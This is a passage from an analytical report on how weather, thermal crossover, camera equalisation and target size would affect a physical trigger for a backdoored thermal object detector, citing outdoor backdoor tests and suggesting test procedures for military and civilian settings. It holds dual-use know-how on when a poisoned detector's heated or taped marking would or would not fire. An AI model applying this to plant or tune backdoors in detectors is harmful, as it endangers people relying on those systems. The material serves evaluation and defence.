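After sunrise, a parked car usually warms faster than the road beneath it. According to *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics*, a U.S. military course for weather forecasters, a surface warms quickly if it absorbs a lot of sunlight, if little of the heat flows into the interior, and if the object can't store much heat. Shape also matters, because an object gains heat through its surface but stores it throughout its mass. The course compares a 1-kilogram cube with 1-metre sides to a cube of the same material with 2-metre sides. The small cube has 6 square metres of surface per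 kilogram and the large one only 3, so the small one changes temperature faster. A car's roof is a thin metal sheet with a lot of surface for its mass, while the road has metres of ground under it.

These properties also make the car cool faster after sunset. According to the U.S. Army's *Battlefield Weather Effects*, most metal targets are hotter than trees and bushes in sunshine and colder than their background at night. In between, the target and background must reach the same apparent temperature, which is called thermal crossover. The manual places this in the early morning and late afternoon. It affects vehicles without an internal heat source and lasts only a few seconds in bright sunshine, but some minutes under cloud.

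A rough calculation gives similar figures. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command requires the cameras in its vehicle measurements to resolve differences of 0.1 °C. Suppose such a camera can't distinguish the car from the road when their temperatures are within 0.1 °C of each other. If the sun warms the car by 1 °C a minute relative to the road, the car goes from 0.1 °C cooler than the road to 0.1 °C warmer in 12 seconds. Under cloud, at 1 °C every 20 minutes, this takes 4 minutes. A detector needs more contrast than the faintest difference a camera can record, so it probably has difficulty detecting the car for longer.

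Air temperature is a poor guide to background temperature. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (*Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, 2025) filmed inert landmines from a drone in Kansas in January and May. Averaged over the two months, the air warmed from 16.3 °C after sunrise to 24 °C at noon, while the ground warmed about twice as much, from 5.2 to 21 °C.

Different backgrounds also change in different ways over the day. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) cites a 24-hour study in which soil and vegetation looked nearly identical from 20:00 to 06:00 and had two to three times as much contrast by day. Water looked colder than the land around it in daylight and warmer after sunset, although its real temperature was fairly steady.

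A marking can also go through thermal crossover. A board at 36.8 °C, the temperature of the warm sign in the outdoor backdoor test, would stand out against a cool car in the morning. It would disappear once the sun had heated the bonnet to the same temperature, and look cold when the bonnet got hotter.

When a car blends into the road, a detector may miss it with or without a trigger. Yin and colleagues' attack success rate excludes cars that the detector misses even without a trigger, so a backdoor could keep a high rate during crossover even though the rate would then be based on only a few cars.

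### Wind, rain and two kinds of heater

Wind brings the temperatures of a vehicle and its background closer to that of the air, and so closer to each other. According to the U.S. Army manual, rain and snow have a similar effect by cooling both. However, a running vehicle may gain contrast in the rain, because rain cools the surroundings but has little effect on the heat of the engine and exhaust.

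A heated marking also has its own source of heat, but how it responds to the weather depends on how it is controlled. One kind of heater holds a fixed temperature by adjusting its power, and the other has a fixed power and settles at whatever temperature balances its losses. For a surface that loses heat mainly to the air, the balance is approximately

$$T - T_{\text{air}} = \frac{P}{hA}$$

where $P$ is the heater's power, $A$ the area of the surface and $h$ a number for how readily the surface loses heat, which rises with wind. With $P$ fixed, the surface stays a constant number of degrees above the air until the wind changes.

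The table compares the two. Both heaters start at 36.8 °C in calm air at 30 °C, and the windy row assumes that wind doubles $h$:

| Weather | Fixed temperature: degrees above air | Power it needs | Fixed power: degrees above air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, 30 °C | 6.8 | 1 × | 6.8 |
| Calm, 5 °C | 31.8 | 4.7 × | 6.8 |
| Windy, 5 °C | 31.8 | 9.4 × | 3.4 |
| Calm, 38 °C | 0 (heater off) | 0 | 6.8 |

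The fixed-temperature heater looks very different in summer and winter, and on a cold, windy day it needs more than nine times its summer power. If it can't supply that much, it runs at its limit and behaves like a fixed-power heater. The fixed-power heater keeps a steadier temperature difference from the air, but its temperature drops from 36.8 to 11.8 °C between the first two rows. Neither keeps a steady difference from the car, which may be far hotter than the air in sunshine and slightly colder on a clear night. The formula also leaves out sunshine on the board, radiation to the sky and evaporating rain, each of which could shift the result by several degrees.

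### Tape under a changing sky

Low-emissivity tape has no heater to control, and its appearance depends mostly on the sky. Infrared-ID's *Thermal Combat ID*, a sales sheet for thermal marking panels, gives −30 °C, or 243 K, as a temperature to which a clear sky can drop. Take tape with an emissivity of 0.1 and a real temperature of 300 K. The apparent-temperature formula gives

$$T_{\text{app}} = \left(0.1\times300^4 + 0.9\times243^4\right)^{1/4} \approx 251\ \text{K}$$

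If a low, warm cloud at 285 K replaces the clear sky, the tape appears at about 287 K. The tape looks 36 degrees warmer, although its real temperature has not changed at all. The next table adds the paint around the tape, with an emissivity of 0.8, and repeats the calculation for a vehicle that has cooled to 280 K:

| Vehicle and tape | Sky | Tape appears at | Paint appears at | Tape compared with paint |
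|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | Clear, 243 K | 250.7 K | 291.1 K | 40.4 K colder |
| 300 K | Cloud, 285 K | 286.6 K | 297.2 K | 10.6 K colder |
| 280 K | Clear, 243 K | 247.5 K | 273.7 K | 26.2 K colder |
| 280 K | Cloud, 285 K | 284.5 K | 281.0 K | 3.5 K warmer |

On the warm vehicle, the cloud removes about three quarters of the contrast. Cooling the vehicle by 20 degrees under a clear sky changes the tape's apparent temperature by only about 3 degrees, so the contrast shrinks mainly because the paint looks colder. In the last row, the tape looks warmer than the paint. This requires the vehicle to be colder than the cloud, which could happen if warm, overcast weather follows a cold night. A backdoor trained to react to a dark rectangle would then receive a faintly bright one.

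In an example of the first row from the forecasters' course, corrugated metal buildings often look cold in thermal images on the hottest summer days because they reflect the sky.

The table applies to tape that reflects only sky, as a horizontal or well-tilted strip might. On a car door, the tape would also reflect the road and nearby buildings, which would reduce the contrast and make it depend less on the clouds. Water emits thermal infrared well, so a wet film hides the tape's low emissivity, which probably explains why dew dimmed the Red Cross markings. Dew tends to form on clear, still nights, when dry tape would look coldest because the sky is cold.

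In a field test in Arizona in autumn 1983, moving clouds changed the thermal scene within minutes. *Search and Target Acquisition in Clear Air* (Newman and Walters, 1989) reports that trained soldiers searched for military vehicles 1,100 to 5,500 metres away, mostly through thermal sights. In hot weather with light cloud, they became much worse at finding vehicles beyond 4,000 metres. Measurements showed that thermal clutter, meaning patches of terrain that draw attention away from the targets, could increase dramatically in such weather.

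People searched for vehicles that carried no special markings, so the test did not measure success rates for a detector or a trigger. But it shows that the background can change as fast as a marking does.

### Between the marking and the lens

Water vapour, droplets and other particles absorb part of the radiation on its way to the camera. The loss is exponential, with each kilometre removing the same fraction of the remaining contrast. In an example from the forecasters' course, a contrast of 10 units falls to 4 at 4 kilometres and to 2, the least the sensor can use, at just over 7 kilometres. In the same air, the tape's 40-degree contrast under a clear sky would shrink to about 16 degrees at 4 kilometres, and its 11-degree contrast under cloud to about 4.

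Over 50 metres, the same air would remove only about 1 percent of the contrast. Fog removes much more, and the course rates its effect on long-wave infrared as moderate to severe, compared with moderate for rain, snow and high humidity. Fog had only a modest effect on the insulated coat that Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested, but this need not conflict with the course's rating, since their volunteers stood at most 7 metres from the camera in that comparison.

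### Detectors from hour to hour

An automatic program detected a larger share of people in drone flights made in the morning than in those made later in the day. In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), it found 77, 81 and 100 percent of the people on three morning flights, 28 to 73 percent on evening flights, and 13 percent on the only mid-afternoon flight. People stand out more in the morning because the ground is cooler. However, the flights were few and took place at different sites, so the time of day may explain only part of the gap.

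Heat also caused more false alarms in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025). The detector's accuracy was above 95 percent in moderate weather at distances of up to 12 metres, but fell to between 75 and 80 percent when the air was hotter than 32 °C. The false positive rate rose from below 2 percent to between 8 and 12 percent, mainly because the detector mistook sun-warmed roadside rocks for deer. Fog, light rain and overcast skies had almost no effect. A detector could probably also mistake warm rocks for a warm rectangular trigger.

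The largest recent measurement of thermal crossover concerns small drones. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) used a public set of thermal videos whose labels mark the frames with crossover. YOLO v8 missed 37.7 percent of the drones in frames without crossover and 65.3 percent in frames with it. Crossover affected more than half of the labelled drones.

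Crossover does not explain all of the 28-point gap. The detector missed 11.9 percent of the drones over water and 67.8 percent in urban scenes. If crossover is more common in cluttered scenes, the clutter may account for some of the misses. Lenhard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects. Many of the drones were also only a few pixels across, unlike a car in a parking lot.

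There is less evidence about cars. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) attributes the poor results of thermal-only detectors above a highway partly to warm asphalt and partly to the camera's low resolution. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) reports that crossover and reversals of warm and cool over time also hurt models that classify each pixel in images of natural landscapes.

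### Detectors from month to month

A fixed camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, supplied the best-known evidence about seasons. Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, in *Seasons in Drift*, a 2021 study, collected eight months of thermal video and trained two person detectors on 100 frames from February. They then tested the detectors on 100 frames from each of three other months, and repeated the experiment after adding 100 training frames from March. The table shows mAP in percent, with each month's average air temperature:

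| Detector and training data | January (−0.5 °C) | April (4.5 °C) | August (16.9 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5, February | 79.3 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| YOLO v5, February and March | 86.9 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, February | 64.0 | 25.6 | 31.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, February and March | 69.9 | 39.1 | 33.8 |

Air temperature can't be the whole explanation. April was only 5 °C warmer than February, yet its scores were about as bad as August's or worse. April was also very humid, averaging 97 percent. Temperature and humidity had the clearest links with accuracy, though both were weak. For YOLO v5, both correlations were about 0.26, so a straight-line relationship with either factor would explain about 7 percent of the variation between images.

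Wind speed and rain had no clear effect in the harbour results, but those detectors looked for people, who stay warm in any weather. The Army manual's warning about wind and rain is mainly about vehicles with no heat of their own. The harbour results may therefore understate how much wind and rain would change the way a parked car or an unheated marking looks in thermal images.

The March frames helped in every month, including January, when the weather closely resembled February's, so some of the improvement must come from having twice as many training images rather than from more varied weather. Variety also helped in a study by Gallagher and colleagues, where landmine detectors trained on images from several seasons and times of day outperformed season-specific ones by 1.8 to 9.6 percent, though the images combined thermal and colour.

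A better detector can avoid much of the seasonal decline. ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022) was a public competition on the harbour videos. The organisers' baseline fell from 15.5 percent in January to 4.4 percent in September, while the top entry scored 30.5 and 29.6 percent in those months, with a low of 23.1 percent in July.

The problem has persisted. *LTDv2* (2025) describes a larger successor dataset, with more than a million frames from nine months and a record of temperature, humidity and sunshine for each clip. In *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, Zaben and Islam (2026) adapted a YOLO v11 detector to thermal images. On the LTDv2 data, it scored 61.0 percent in February and 43.8 percent in April. Fourteen teams reached the final phase of a 2026 competition on the same dataset, but Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image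 Object Detection Challenge*, still found failures that depended on the month. Zaben and Islam also list sensor recalibration among the causes of drift, so the weather may not be the only cause.

### Has anyone measured this for a trigger?

These effects are well established for thermal images and unpoisoned detectors, but nobody appears to have measured them for a backdoor trigger. Yin and colleagues varied the temperature of their outdoor sign but tested it only in hot weather.

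The seasonal results don't measure how much a trigger's success rate would fall. A detector learns its trigger from the same kind of images it uses to learn cars and people, so a trigger that appears only in February footage would probably be less reliable by August. Nikolov and colleagues show examples in which people and their background swap light and dark between seasons, so a marking that looked bright in the training images might look dark later. But a large plain rectangle may be easier to recognise in changed weather than a distant person.

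Testers could adapt a U.S. Army procedure for measuring an inactive vehicle over a full 24-hour cycle of sun and darkness while recording the weather. They could film the vehicle with and without the marking every hour and run both sets of images through a poisoned and an unpoisoned detector. They would need to add tests in bad weather, because the Army's standard conditions exclude rain, fog, snow, high wind and dust, and require vehicles to be free of mud.

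## How does the camera's processing change the marking?

A marking at the same temperature can appear light grey in one frame and nearly black in another, because the camera's software sets its grey level according to what else is in view.

### From heat reading to grey level

The sensor's raw 14- or 16-bit readings make a poor picture because neighbouring elements respond slightly differently to the same radiation and all of them drift as the camera warms up. Non-uniformity correction compensates by multiplying each pixel's reading by a gain and adding an offset, both specific to that pixel.

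The drift never stops, so the camera has to repeat the correction, usually every two to five minutes according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues. Some cameras briefly close a shutter so every pixel measures the same uniform surface. Lenhard and colleagues noticed brief interruptions of this kind in a public set of drone videos, each followed by a cleaner picture. Modern vehicle cameras commonly avoid the interruption by estimating the correction from the passing scene.

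Equalisation then reduces the thousands of possible readings to 256 grey levels. The simplest method sets the coldest reading in the frame to 0 and the hottest to 255, and places everything else in proportion:

$$p = 255\,\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

Here $S$ is the pixel's corrected reading and $p$ its grey level. A single very hot spot can stretch this scale. FLIR's *LWIR Video Camera Application Note* (2014) describes a linear mode that typically spreads the middle 90 percent of readings over the grey scale and shows the lowest and highest 5 percent as pure black or white.

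Histogram equalisation instead assigns grey levels according to pixel counts. If sky fills 60 percent of the picture, it gets 60 percent of the grey levels, even if its temperature hardly varies. Plateau equalisation, which FLIR generally recommends, caps the number of pixels that count towards any one reading, so a large sky leaves more grey levels for everything else. Bhupathiraju and colleagues estimate that the vehicle-camera vendors that use it have a combined market share of about 42 percent. Military systems have also long used the method. *Scene-based algorithm for improved FLIR performance* (Gruben, Neiswander and colleagues, 2000) describes it in the LITENING II, an aircraft targeting pod.

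In most of the public drone datasets that Lenhard and colleagues reviewed, the conversion to grey levels changed from frame to frame. Reversing it requires the camera's settings, which datasets seldom include. Some cameras also sharpen the picture or raise the contrast region by region, so two equally warm spots in one frame can have different grey levels.

### When something hotter comes into view

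The warm sign in the outdoor backdoor test was at 36.8 °C. If readings rise linearly with temperature, the simplest method gives a patch at that temperature a grey level of 255 × 21.8/25, or about 222, in a scene that runs from 15 to 40 °C. When an object at 150 °C enters the view, the patch's grey level drops to 255 × 21.8/135, or about 41.

As in the earlier example of the lorry's exhaust, a backdoor gated to bright patches would probably not fire. A backdoor gated to levels 0 to 63 might fire, because the patch now appears dark even though it is warm. But the hot object also reduces the contrast between the patch and the car. A car at 30 °C drops from level 153 to 28, and the patch goes from 69 levels brighter than the car to only 13. A detector that learned its trigger from clearly visible blocks might not recognise such a faint one.

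Other conversions react differently. The hot object in the table fills 1 percent of the picture. In the last column, a large sunlit wall at 39 °C replaces it and fills 30 percent. The patch starts out warmer than 97 percent of the pixels, and the middle 90 percent of them lie between 17 and 35 °C.

| Conversion | Patch at first | With the 150 °C object | With the 39 °C wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, coldest to hottest | 222 | 41 | 222 |
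| Linear, with 5 percent cut off at each end | 255 | 255 | about 230 |
| Full histogram equalisation | 247 | 245 | 171 |
| Linear, frozen at 15 to 40 °C | 222 | 222 | 222 |

With plain linear scaling, the patch's grey level depends on the hottest temperature in view and hardly at all on the size of the hot object. If the scaling cuts off the hottest 5 percent of pixels, a hot object in a 640 by 512 image would have to cover more than about 128 by 128 pixels to stretch the scale by itself. With histogram equalisation, the grey level depends on how many pixels are colder than the patch, so a small exhaust barely changes it, however hot, while a large, moderately warm wall pushes the patch out of the bright range.

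The change can also be gradual. FLIR explains in *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark* that users can slow the camera's reaction to new objects, and that systems that analyse images automatically often use the slowest setting. A patch would then fade over many frames instead of dropping from 222 to 41 at once. In one sequence, a detector lost a drone that was still visible, which Lenhard and colleagues attribute to an abrupt change in the contrast of the whole picture. This is a single example, and they inferred the cause from the pictures.

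### When the whole scene changes temperature

Scaling can also keep a marking's brightness steady. If the scene cools from 15–40 °C to 0–25 °C and the patch cools by the same 15 degrees, to 21.8 °C, the linear formula again gives 222. The formula divides one temperature difference by another, so the result stays the same when a constant is added to every temperature or when every difference doubles.

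A backdoor trained in summer could therefore keep working in winter if its marking stayed at the same relative position between the coldest and hottest things in view. Under plain linear scaling, the hottest thing in view gets a pixel value of 255 whatever its temperature. If that were the marking, a bright gate would benefit, but a gate meant to distinguish two moderately warm ranges would be useless because both would look white.

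Real scenes rarely shift so evenly, and cameras also limit how far they stretch a low-contrast scene. In one example in FLIR's application note, the image of a paper cup slightly warmer than the wall behind it left many grey levels unused at the default setting. In fog or after rain, when everything is at nearly the same temperature, the marking might look much weaker than the formula predicts.

### Tests with a heat lamp

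Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured how much a hot object dims the rest of the picture. They used three cameras intended for vehicles or drones, the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the XK-C130, and a reptile lamp that reaches 240 °C. With the lamp 3 metres from the T2S and a pedestrian at 5 metres, the pedestrian's brightness fell by 83 percent as the lamp heated up, then levelled off at a loss of 91 percent. Moving the pedestrian made no difference, as expected if the software rescales the whole picture. Moving the lamp back to 20 metres reduced the loss to 50 percent, probably because the lamp was only 10 centimetres wide and blur lowered its peak brightness.

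The linear formula fitted these measurements once the team multiplied it by 0.83. That factor could push a patch outside a trigger's gate even with no hot object in view. For example, a patch that the plain formula puts at 222 would be at 185 on this camera, just below a gate that starts at 192.

The team then simulated the lamp's effect in the FLIR street images. Once the simulated lamp reached 150 °C, the mAP for pedestrians fell below 10 percent on all three detectors, from 35 percent for YOLO v5, 30 percent for YOLO v8 and 73 percent for Faster R-CNN. Outdoors, with images from the T2S and the Boson, the detectors missed a crossing pedestrian every time, by night and by day. For the night test, the team had set the Boson to behave linearly. The detectors did better with images from the XK-C130, which has its own equalisation method, but even the best one found the pedestrian at most 46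 percent of the time at night.

None of these detectors were poisoned, and none of the images contained a trigger. It is fairly safe to infer that a trigger would dim in the same way, because the software applies the same scaling to every pixel. How a poisoned detector would respond to the dimmed trigger is much less certain.

### How common is linear scaling?

Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the dimming to plateau equalisation. They say the software counts the pixels at each reading in a histogram, cuts off the peaks above a plateau limit and redistributes what it has cut. If no peak reaches the limit, nothing is redistributed and the scaling becomes linear. They found that no peak reached a limit of 2500 in 19 percent of the FLIR images, 35 percent of the ASL set and 61 percent of the LTIR set. At a limit of 3500, the shares were 32, 56 and 70 percent.

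FLIR's application note describes the opposite effect, with a low plateau value making the scaling nearly linear and a high one bringing it close to full histogram equalisation. The arithmetic supports this for the method FLIR describes. If the plateau value is so low that the pixel count of every reading in the picture reaches it, every reading gets an equal share of the grey levels, which is roughly linear. If it is so high that no pixel count reaches it, each reading's share depends only on its pixel count, which is full equalisation. The note gives a default value of 150, far below the 1000 to 4095 that Bhupathiraju and colleagues call typical.

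The percentages depend on this explanation, although the measured loss of brightness does not. If FLIR's account applies, a small hot object would dim a marking least in the images below the limit. The counts also depend on image size, because a small image has fewer pixels that can share any one reading. The figures of 19, 35 and 61 percent are therefore weak evidence of how often a hot object would dim a marking on the road.

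### Shapes left behind by the correction

Non-uniformity correction can add a shape to the picture. In cameras that estimate the correction from the scene, a hot object that stays in one place can raise the offset for the pixels it covers. The software then subtracts too much from those pixels, and when the object leaves, a dark shape remains until the next correction. The shape was darkest about 31 seconds after the correction in the T2S camera, and after 2 minutes and 48 seconds in the Boson. On simulated images, human-shaped dark areas made Faster R-CNN detect a pedestrian every time.

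For a thermal backdoor, an accidental trigger is the more likely problem. The exhaust of a lorry waiting ahead at a traffic light could leave a dark patch in the image, and the patch could later overlap a car. A detector poisoned with dark blocks might then miss the car, even though nobody had marked it. The patch would stay in one place in the image while the car moved, which would help an investigator recognise the cause.

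A moderately warm marking is less likely to leave such a shape. In the laboratory, a source half a metre from the camera had to be at least 60 °C to have a measurable effect after 30 seconds. But if a sign stands in front of a fixed camera for hours, the software might gradually subtract part of the sign's warmth, because this kind of correction relies on a changing scene to average out individual objects. A camera with a shutter would avoid this.

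Bhupathiraju and colleagues also found that infrared from hot objects can reflect inside the lens and produce an upside-down copy on the opposite side of the picture. The source had to reach about 80 °C for the copy to fool detectors reliably, so a sign at 36.8 °C should not cause this.

### Would temperature readings be steadier?

Many thermal cameras can also output their data before equalisation. FLIR explains in *Can auto-exposure be turned on and off in Boson?* that a given temperature keeps the same pixel value in this output when hotter or colder objects enter the view. After equalisation, the value generally changes, although users can prevent this by freezing the conversion.

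Some cameras go further and convert the readings into temperatures. Richards (2021), in *FLIR Systems Infrared Imaging Radiometry Handbook*, describes how technicians point the camera at blackbodies of known temperature, record the sensor's output and calculate the coefficients that link the two. The result is still an apparent temperature, and the link holds only for data taken before equalisation. FLIR does not test what happens when someone converts an ordinary 8-bit picture back into temperatures, according to FLIR's *Can I convert 8-bit AGC’d data to temperature in manual AGC mode?*

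A fixed temperature scale would stop the 150 °C object from changing the patch's grey level, but the trigger could then fail when the weather changes. Suppose a developer assigns grey levels 0 to 255 to temperatures from −20 to 60 °C. The patch at 36.8 °C gets 181. In the colder scene described earlier, where the patch cools to 21.8 °C, it gets 133, whereas scene-adjusted scaling would have kept it at 222.

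Measurement error can also change the patch's pixel value. The *Lepton Engineering Datasheet Rev200*, for a small and inexpensive FLIR camera, gives an accuracy of ±5 °C for a surface at 35 °C in the more sensitive of two modes, and ±10 °C in the other. An error of up to 5 °C in either direction could put the patch anywhere from 165 to 197 on the fixed scale. A gate from 128 to 191 would include most of that range but exclude values above 191.

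Developers also have a reason to avoid fixed scales. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Chameleon*, trained detectors on the same FLIR street images after converting them in different ways. They then tested the detectors on other FLIR images and on images from a suburb in South Korea. The table gives mAP in percent for two of the detectors:

| Conversion | YOLOX, FLIR | YOLOX, Korea | Sparse R-CNN, FLIR | Sparse R-CNN, Korea |
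|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, coldest to hottest | 81.6 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Linear, with 1 percent cut off at each end | 75.4 | 80.6 | 61.8 | 45.4 |
| Histogram equalisation | 64.9 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 20.0 |
| Fixed scale for all 14-bit values | 63.3 | 70.4 | 24.9 | 9.5 |

The fixed scale came last in every column. It covers every value a 14-bit reading can have, so an ordinary street takes up only a narrow band of it. A narrower fixed scale might do better. Lee and colleagues improved on all four methods by converting the readings to degrees Celsius, which puts different cameras on one scale, and letting a small network learn the conversion along with the detector. With this method, Sparse R-CNN scored 70.5 percent on the FLIR images and 73.2 percent on the Korean ones. If an attacker poisoned the data for such a system, the network could learn a conversion that made the trigger stand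 out. Lee and colleagues had no reason to test this possibility.

Another approach compares each spot with its immediate surroundings. *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) describes a system for finding defects in building walls. It subtracts the local background from the temperature readings and keeps warmer and cooler deviations separate. A patch 6.8 degrees warmer than the car around it would still show that difference if a hot lorry drove past, at least until the system normalised the result.

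### Training on one camera and using another

A company might train its detector on public images and then install it behind a camera that converts heat to brightness differently. Lenhard and colleagues measured the effect with two cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec, that filmed the same drone flights. They trained YOLO v8 on one camera's images and tested it on the other's, with an overlap threshold of 0.25. The detector trained on InfraTec images scored 61.4 percent on FLIR images, close to the 62.5 percent of a detector trained on FLIR images. The detector trained on FLIR images scored 45.9 percent on InfraTec images, compared with 69.0 percent for a detector trained on InfraTec images.

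The cameras also differed in resolution, lens and viewing position, so their processing explains only part of the loss. The result still suggests that success on one camera is a poor predictor of success on another, and that the direction of the change matters.

No such measurement exists for backdoors, since Yin and colleagues used only one camera outdoors. The grey blocks in their digital tests never went through a camera's processing, so a block of level 192 stayed at 192 whatever the rest of the scene contained. The grey level of a real patch would have varied from frame to frame.

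Some cameras can also switch between white-hot mode, where warm objects are bright, and black-hot mode, where they are dark. Switching to black-hot changes a patch's pixel value from 222 to 33, which moves it from the brightest of the four gates to the darkest. But it also inverts the brightness of cars and people, so a detector trained on white-hot images would probably do badly on unmarked objects, and its user would notice.

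False colours may cause more trouble. Lenhard and colleagues found that detectors trained on grey images scored at most 9.5 percent on a dataset that shows heat in colours, while a detector trained on that dataset scored 41.8 percent. The dataset also shows drones from the air, so the colours may not be the only cause of the gap. A detector that learned the trigger as a grey block would probably recognise it in false colours no better than the grey-trained detectors recognised the drones.

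To examine these effects without refilming, testers can save the camera's raw readings of a marked and an unmarked car, convert the same frames in several ways, and run each version through a poisoned and an unpoisoned detector.

### Varying the contrast during training

Developers often vary the brightness and contrast of training images at random to make a detector less sensitive to such differences. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that this is why YOLO v8's scores declined more gradually than the other two detectors' scores as the lamp got hotter, but they did not test this explanation.

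If some of the images are poisoned, the developer unknowingly varies the trigger too. This should make an ungated trigger work across a wider range of grey levels, because the detector sees the patch at many levels, always with a false label. Experiments on colour images suggest the same effect. Dunnett and colleagues describe an earlier attack that became more effective when it added varied images of real triggers to the training data.

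A temperature gate is more vulnerable to this. Suppose the developer's software darkens a poisoned image by 30 percent. A patch at grey level 222 drops to 155, outside the gate, but the car keeps its false label. In another image, the software brightens a counter-example trigger from 180 to 234, inside the gate, and that car keeps its correct label. Grey level alone no longer separates the two cases, so the detector might react to patches at any temperature, or at none. Because the software changes the whole image at once, the detector might also learn to compare the patch with the rest of the picture. Such a gate could still work after changes that break one based on grey level. If the software also inverts images at random, warm and cold patches become hard to tell apart by any rule.

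Nobody appears to have tested these possibilities, and random changes can lower the detector's overall accuracy. When Lee and colleagues applied them to Sparse R-CNN, its mAP fell from 63.0 percent to 58.5 with random brightness, 57.7 with inversion and 55.9 with gamma correction, which changes mid-greys more than black or white. Accuracy on large objects improved, so a developer who cares mostly about nearby cars might still use them.

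### Remedies in the camera

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a fix for each of the three weaknesses. The first makes equalisation ignore sharp spikes in the histogram, which very hot sources produce. With this change, Faster R-CNN found a pedestrian next to a heat lamp in 96.3 percent of frames at 20 metres and in all frames at 10 and 5 metres. On 565 street images with ordinary heat sources such as sunlight, the new method produced nearly the same pictures as normal plateau equalisation, with an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1.

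The second remedy stops updating a pixel's offset if it has risen in too many consecutive frames (600 for the Boson) and resumes once it falls. This removed the dark shape in the team's test. A pedestrian who stood in front of the camera for five minutes remained easy to detect. The third remedy detects very hot regions and darkens the spot on the opposite side of the picture where a reflection would appear. This suppressed every false copy in the test. The team worked mostly with one small lamp at short distances, and larger heat sources could behave differently.

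These remedies would make the camera more reliable, but none of them targets a backdoor, so a developer who installs all three would still need to check the detector itself. The first could even help a backdoor, because keeping a passing exhaust from changing the brightness of everything else would also keep a warm patch within the brightness range that a poisoned detector had learned. The second and third should reduce accidental triggers by removing shapes that no real object produced.

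## Would such a trigger carry over to military targets and combined sensors?

The physical backdoor test used a small uncooled camera in a parking lot and at the roadside. A military detector may have to find an armoured vehicle, with hot tracks and a large engine, from kilometres away. Its camera may work in the mid-wave band and have a cooled sensor, which can record fainter differences in heat. The detector may also combine the thermal image with a colour image or laser measurements.

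Public thermal images of military targets are scarce. The main collection comes from the U.S. Army's night-vision directorate, and *YOLOatr* describes it as the largest public thermal dataset of military ground vehicles. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) dates the recordings to 2006. They show only ten vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, in a desert 1 to 5 kilometres from the camera. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) counts 286 visible and mid-wave infrared videos of 1,800 frames each, or about 515,000 frames. Nobody appears to have published a backdoor test that uses these recordings.

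### How many pixels does a marking cover?

Suppose each pixel of a camera covers an angle of 0.1 milliradians, which is 1 centimetre for every 100 metres of distance. The table shows the size in pixels of an army identification panel, 0.61 by 0.76 metres, and of a tank-sized vehicle seen from the side, 7 metres long and 2.3 metres high:

| Distance | One pixel covers | Panel | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
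| 500 m | 5 cm | 12 × 15 | 140 × 46 |
| 1 km | 10 cm | 6 × 8 | 70 × 23 |
| 2 km | 20 cm | 3 × 4 | 35 × 12 |
| 5 km | 50 cm | 1 × 2 | 14 × 5 |

Even the estimate of 3 by 4 pixels at 2 kilometres is optimistic. The panel's edges rarely line up with pixel borders, so usually only about 2 by 3 pixels lie wholly on the panel. The surrounding pixels mix signal from the panel and the vehicle, and lens blur spreads the panel's signal further.

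The panel covers about 3 percent of the vehicle's bounding box at every distance. In the digital tests by Yin and colleagues, patches that small relative to the car's box triggered the backdoor reliably but reduced clean accuracy. But 3 percent of the box is thousands of pixels on a car that fills half the image, and only about 12 pixels on the vehicle at 2 kilometres.

The range-affecting strips are a better comparison because the team set their size in pixels. The shortest strip had five times the area of the panel at 2 kilometres, and it already caused a large loss of clean accuracy. A detector might learn a smaller trigger, but it would probably make so many mistakes on unmarked vehicles that a buyer would reject it.

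The attacker could use a larger marking, but one that covered 16 percent of the vehicle's box, the size that did least harm to clean accuracy, would have to be about 1.6 metres square, which is hard to explain on a vehicle. A longer lens would also help by putting more pixels on the marking, but it narrows the view, so someone or something else has to find the vehicle first.

### Mid-wave cameras and hot vehicles

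The radiation of a warm surface rises much faster with temperature in the mid-wave band than in the long-wave band. Planck's law gives a blackbody's radiation at a single wavelength:

$$M \propto \frac{1}{e^{14388/(\lambda T)}-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength in micrometres and $T$ the temperature in kelvin. At 4 micrometres, an exhaust at 150 °C emits about 33 times as much as a surface at 27 °C with the same emissivity. At 10 micrometres, it emits only about 4 times as much.

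This makes a mild trigger harder to see next to a hot engine. The warm sign in the outdoor test was at 36.8 °C. In a scene that ranges from 15 °C to the temperature of the exhaust, a camera that maps radiation linearly to grey levels would show a patch that warm at grey level 27 at 10 micrometres, but at only 7, nearly black, at 4 micrometres. Equalisation methods that ignore small hot spots would reduce the problem.

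Metal tape has a different problem in the mid-wave band, where sunlight contains much more radiation than in the long-wave band. At 4 micrometres, rough bare metal in full sun can scatter up to about four times as much radiation as a blackbody at 27 °C emits. At 10 micrometres, it scatters only about 1 percent as much as the blackbody emits. The same tape could therefore appear cold in a long-wave image and bright in a mid-wave one. Smooth film would flash only when it reflected the sun into the lens. In the mid-wave band, a backdoor trained on dark blocks might fail to activate in daylight but activate at night.

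The vehicles also have more warm patches than the cars in street images. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the vehicles in the Army videos show uneven heat distribution. At 2 kilometres, a warm panel of a few pixels could look much like an engine grille or an exhaust. But the vehicles were filmed driving in circles, so most of the engines must have been running, and the videos would be a poor guide to a tank that has stood cold all night.

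### Where would poisoned images come from?

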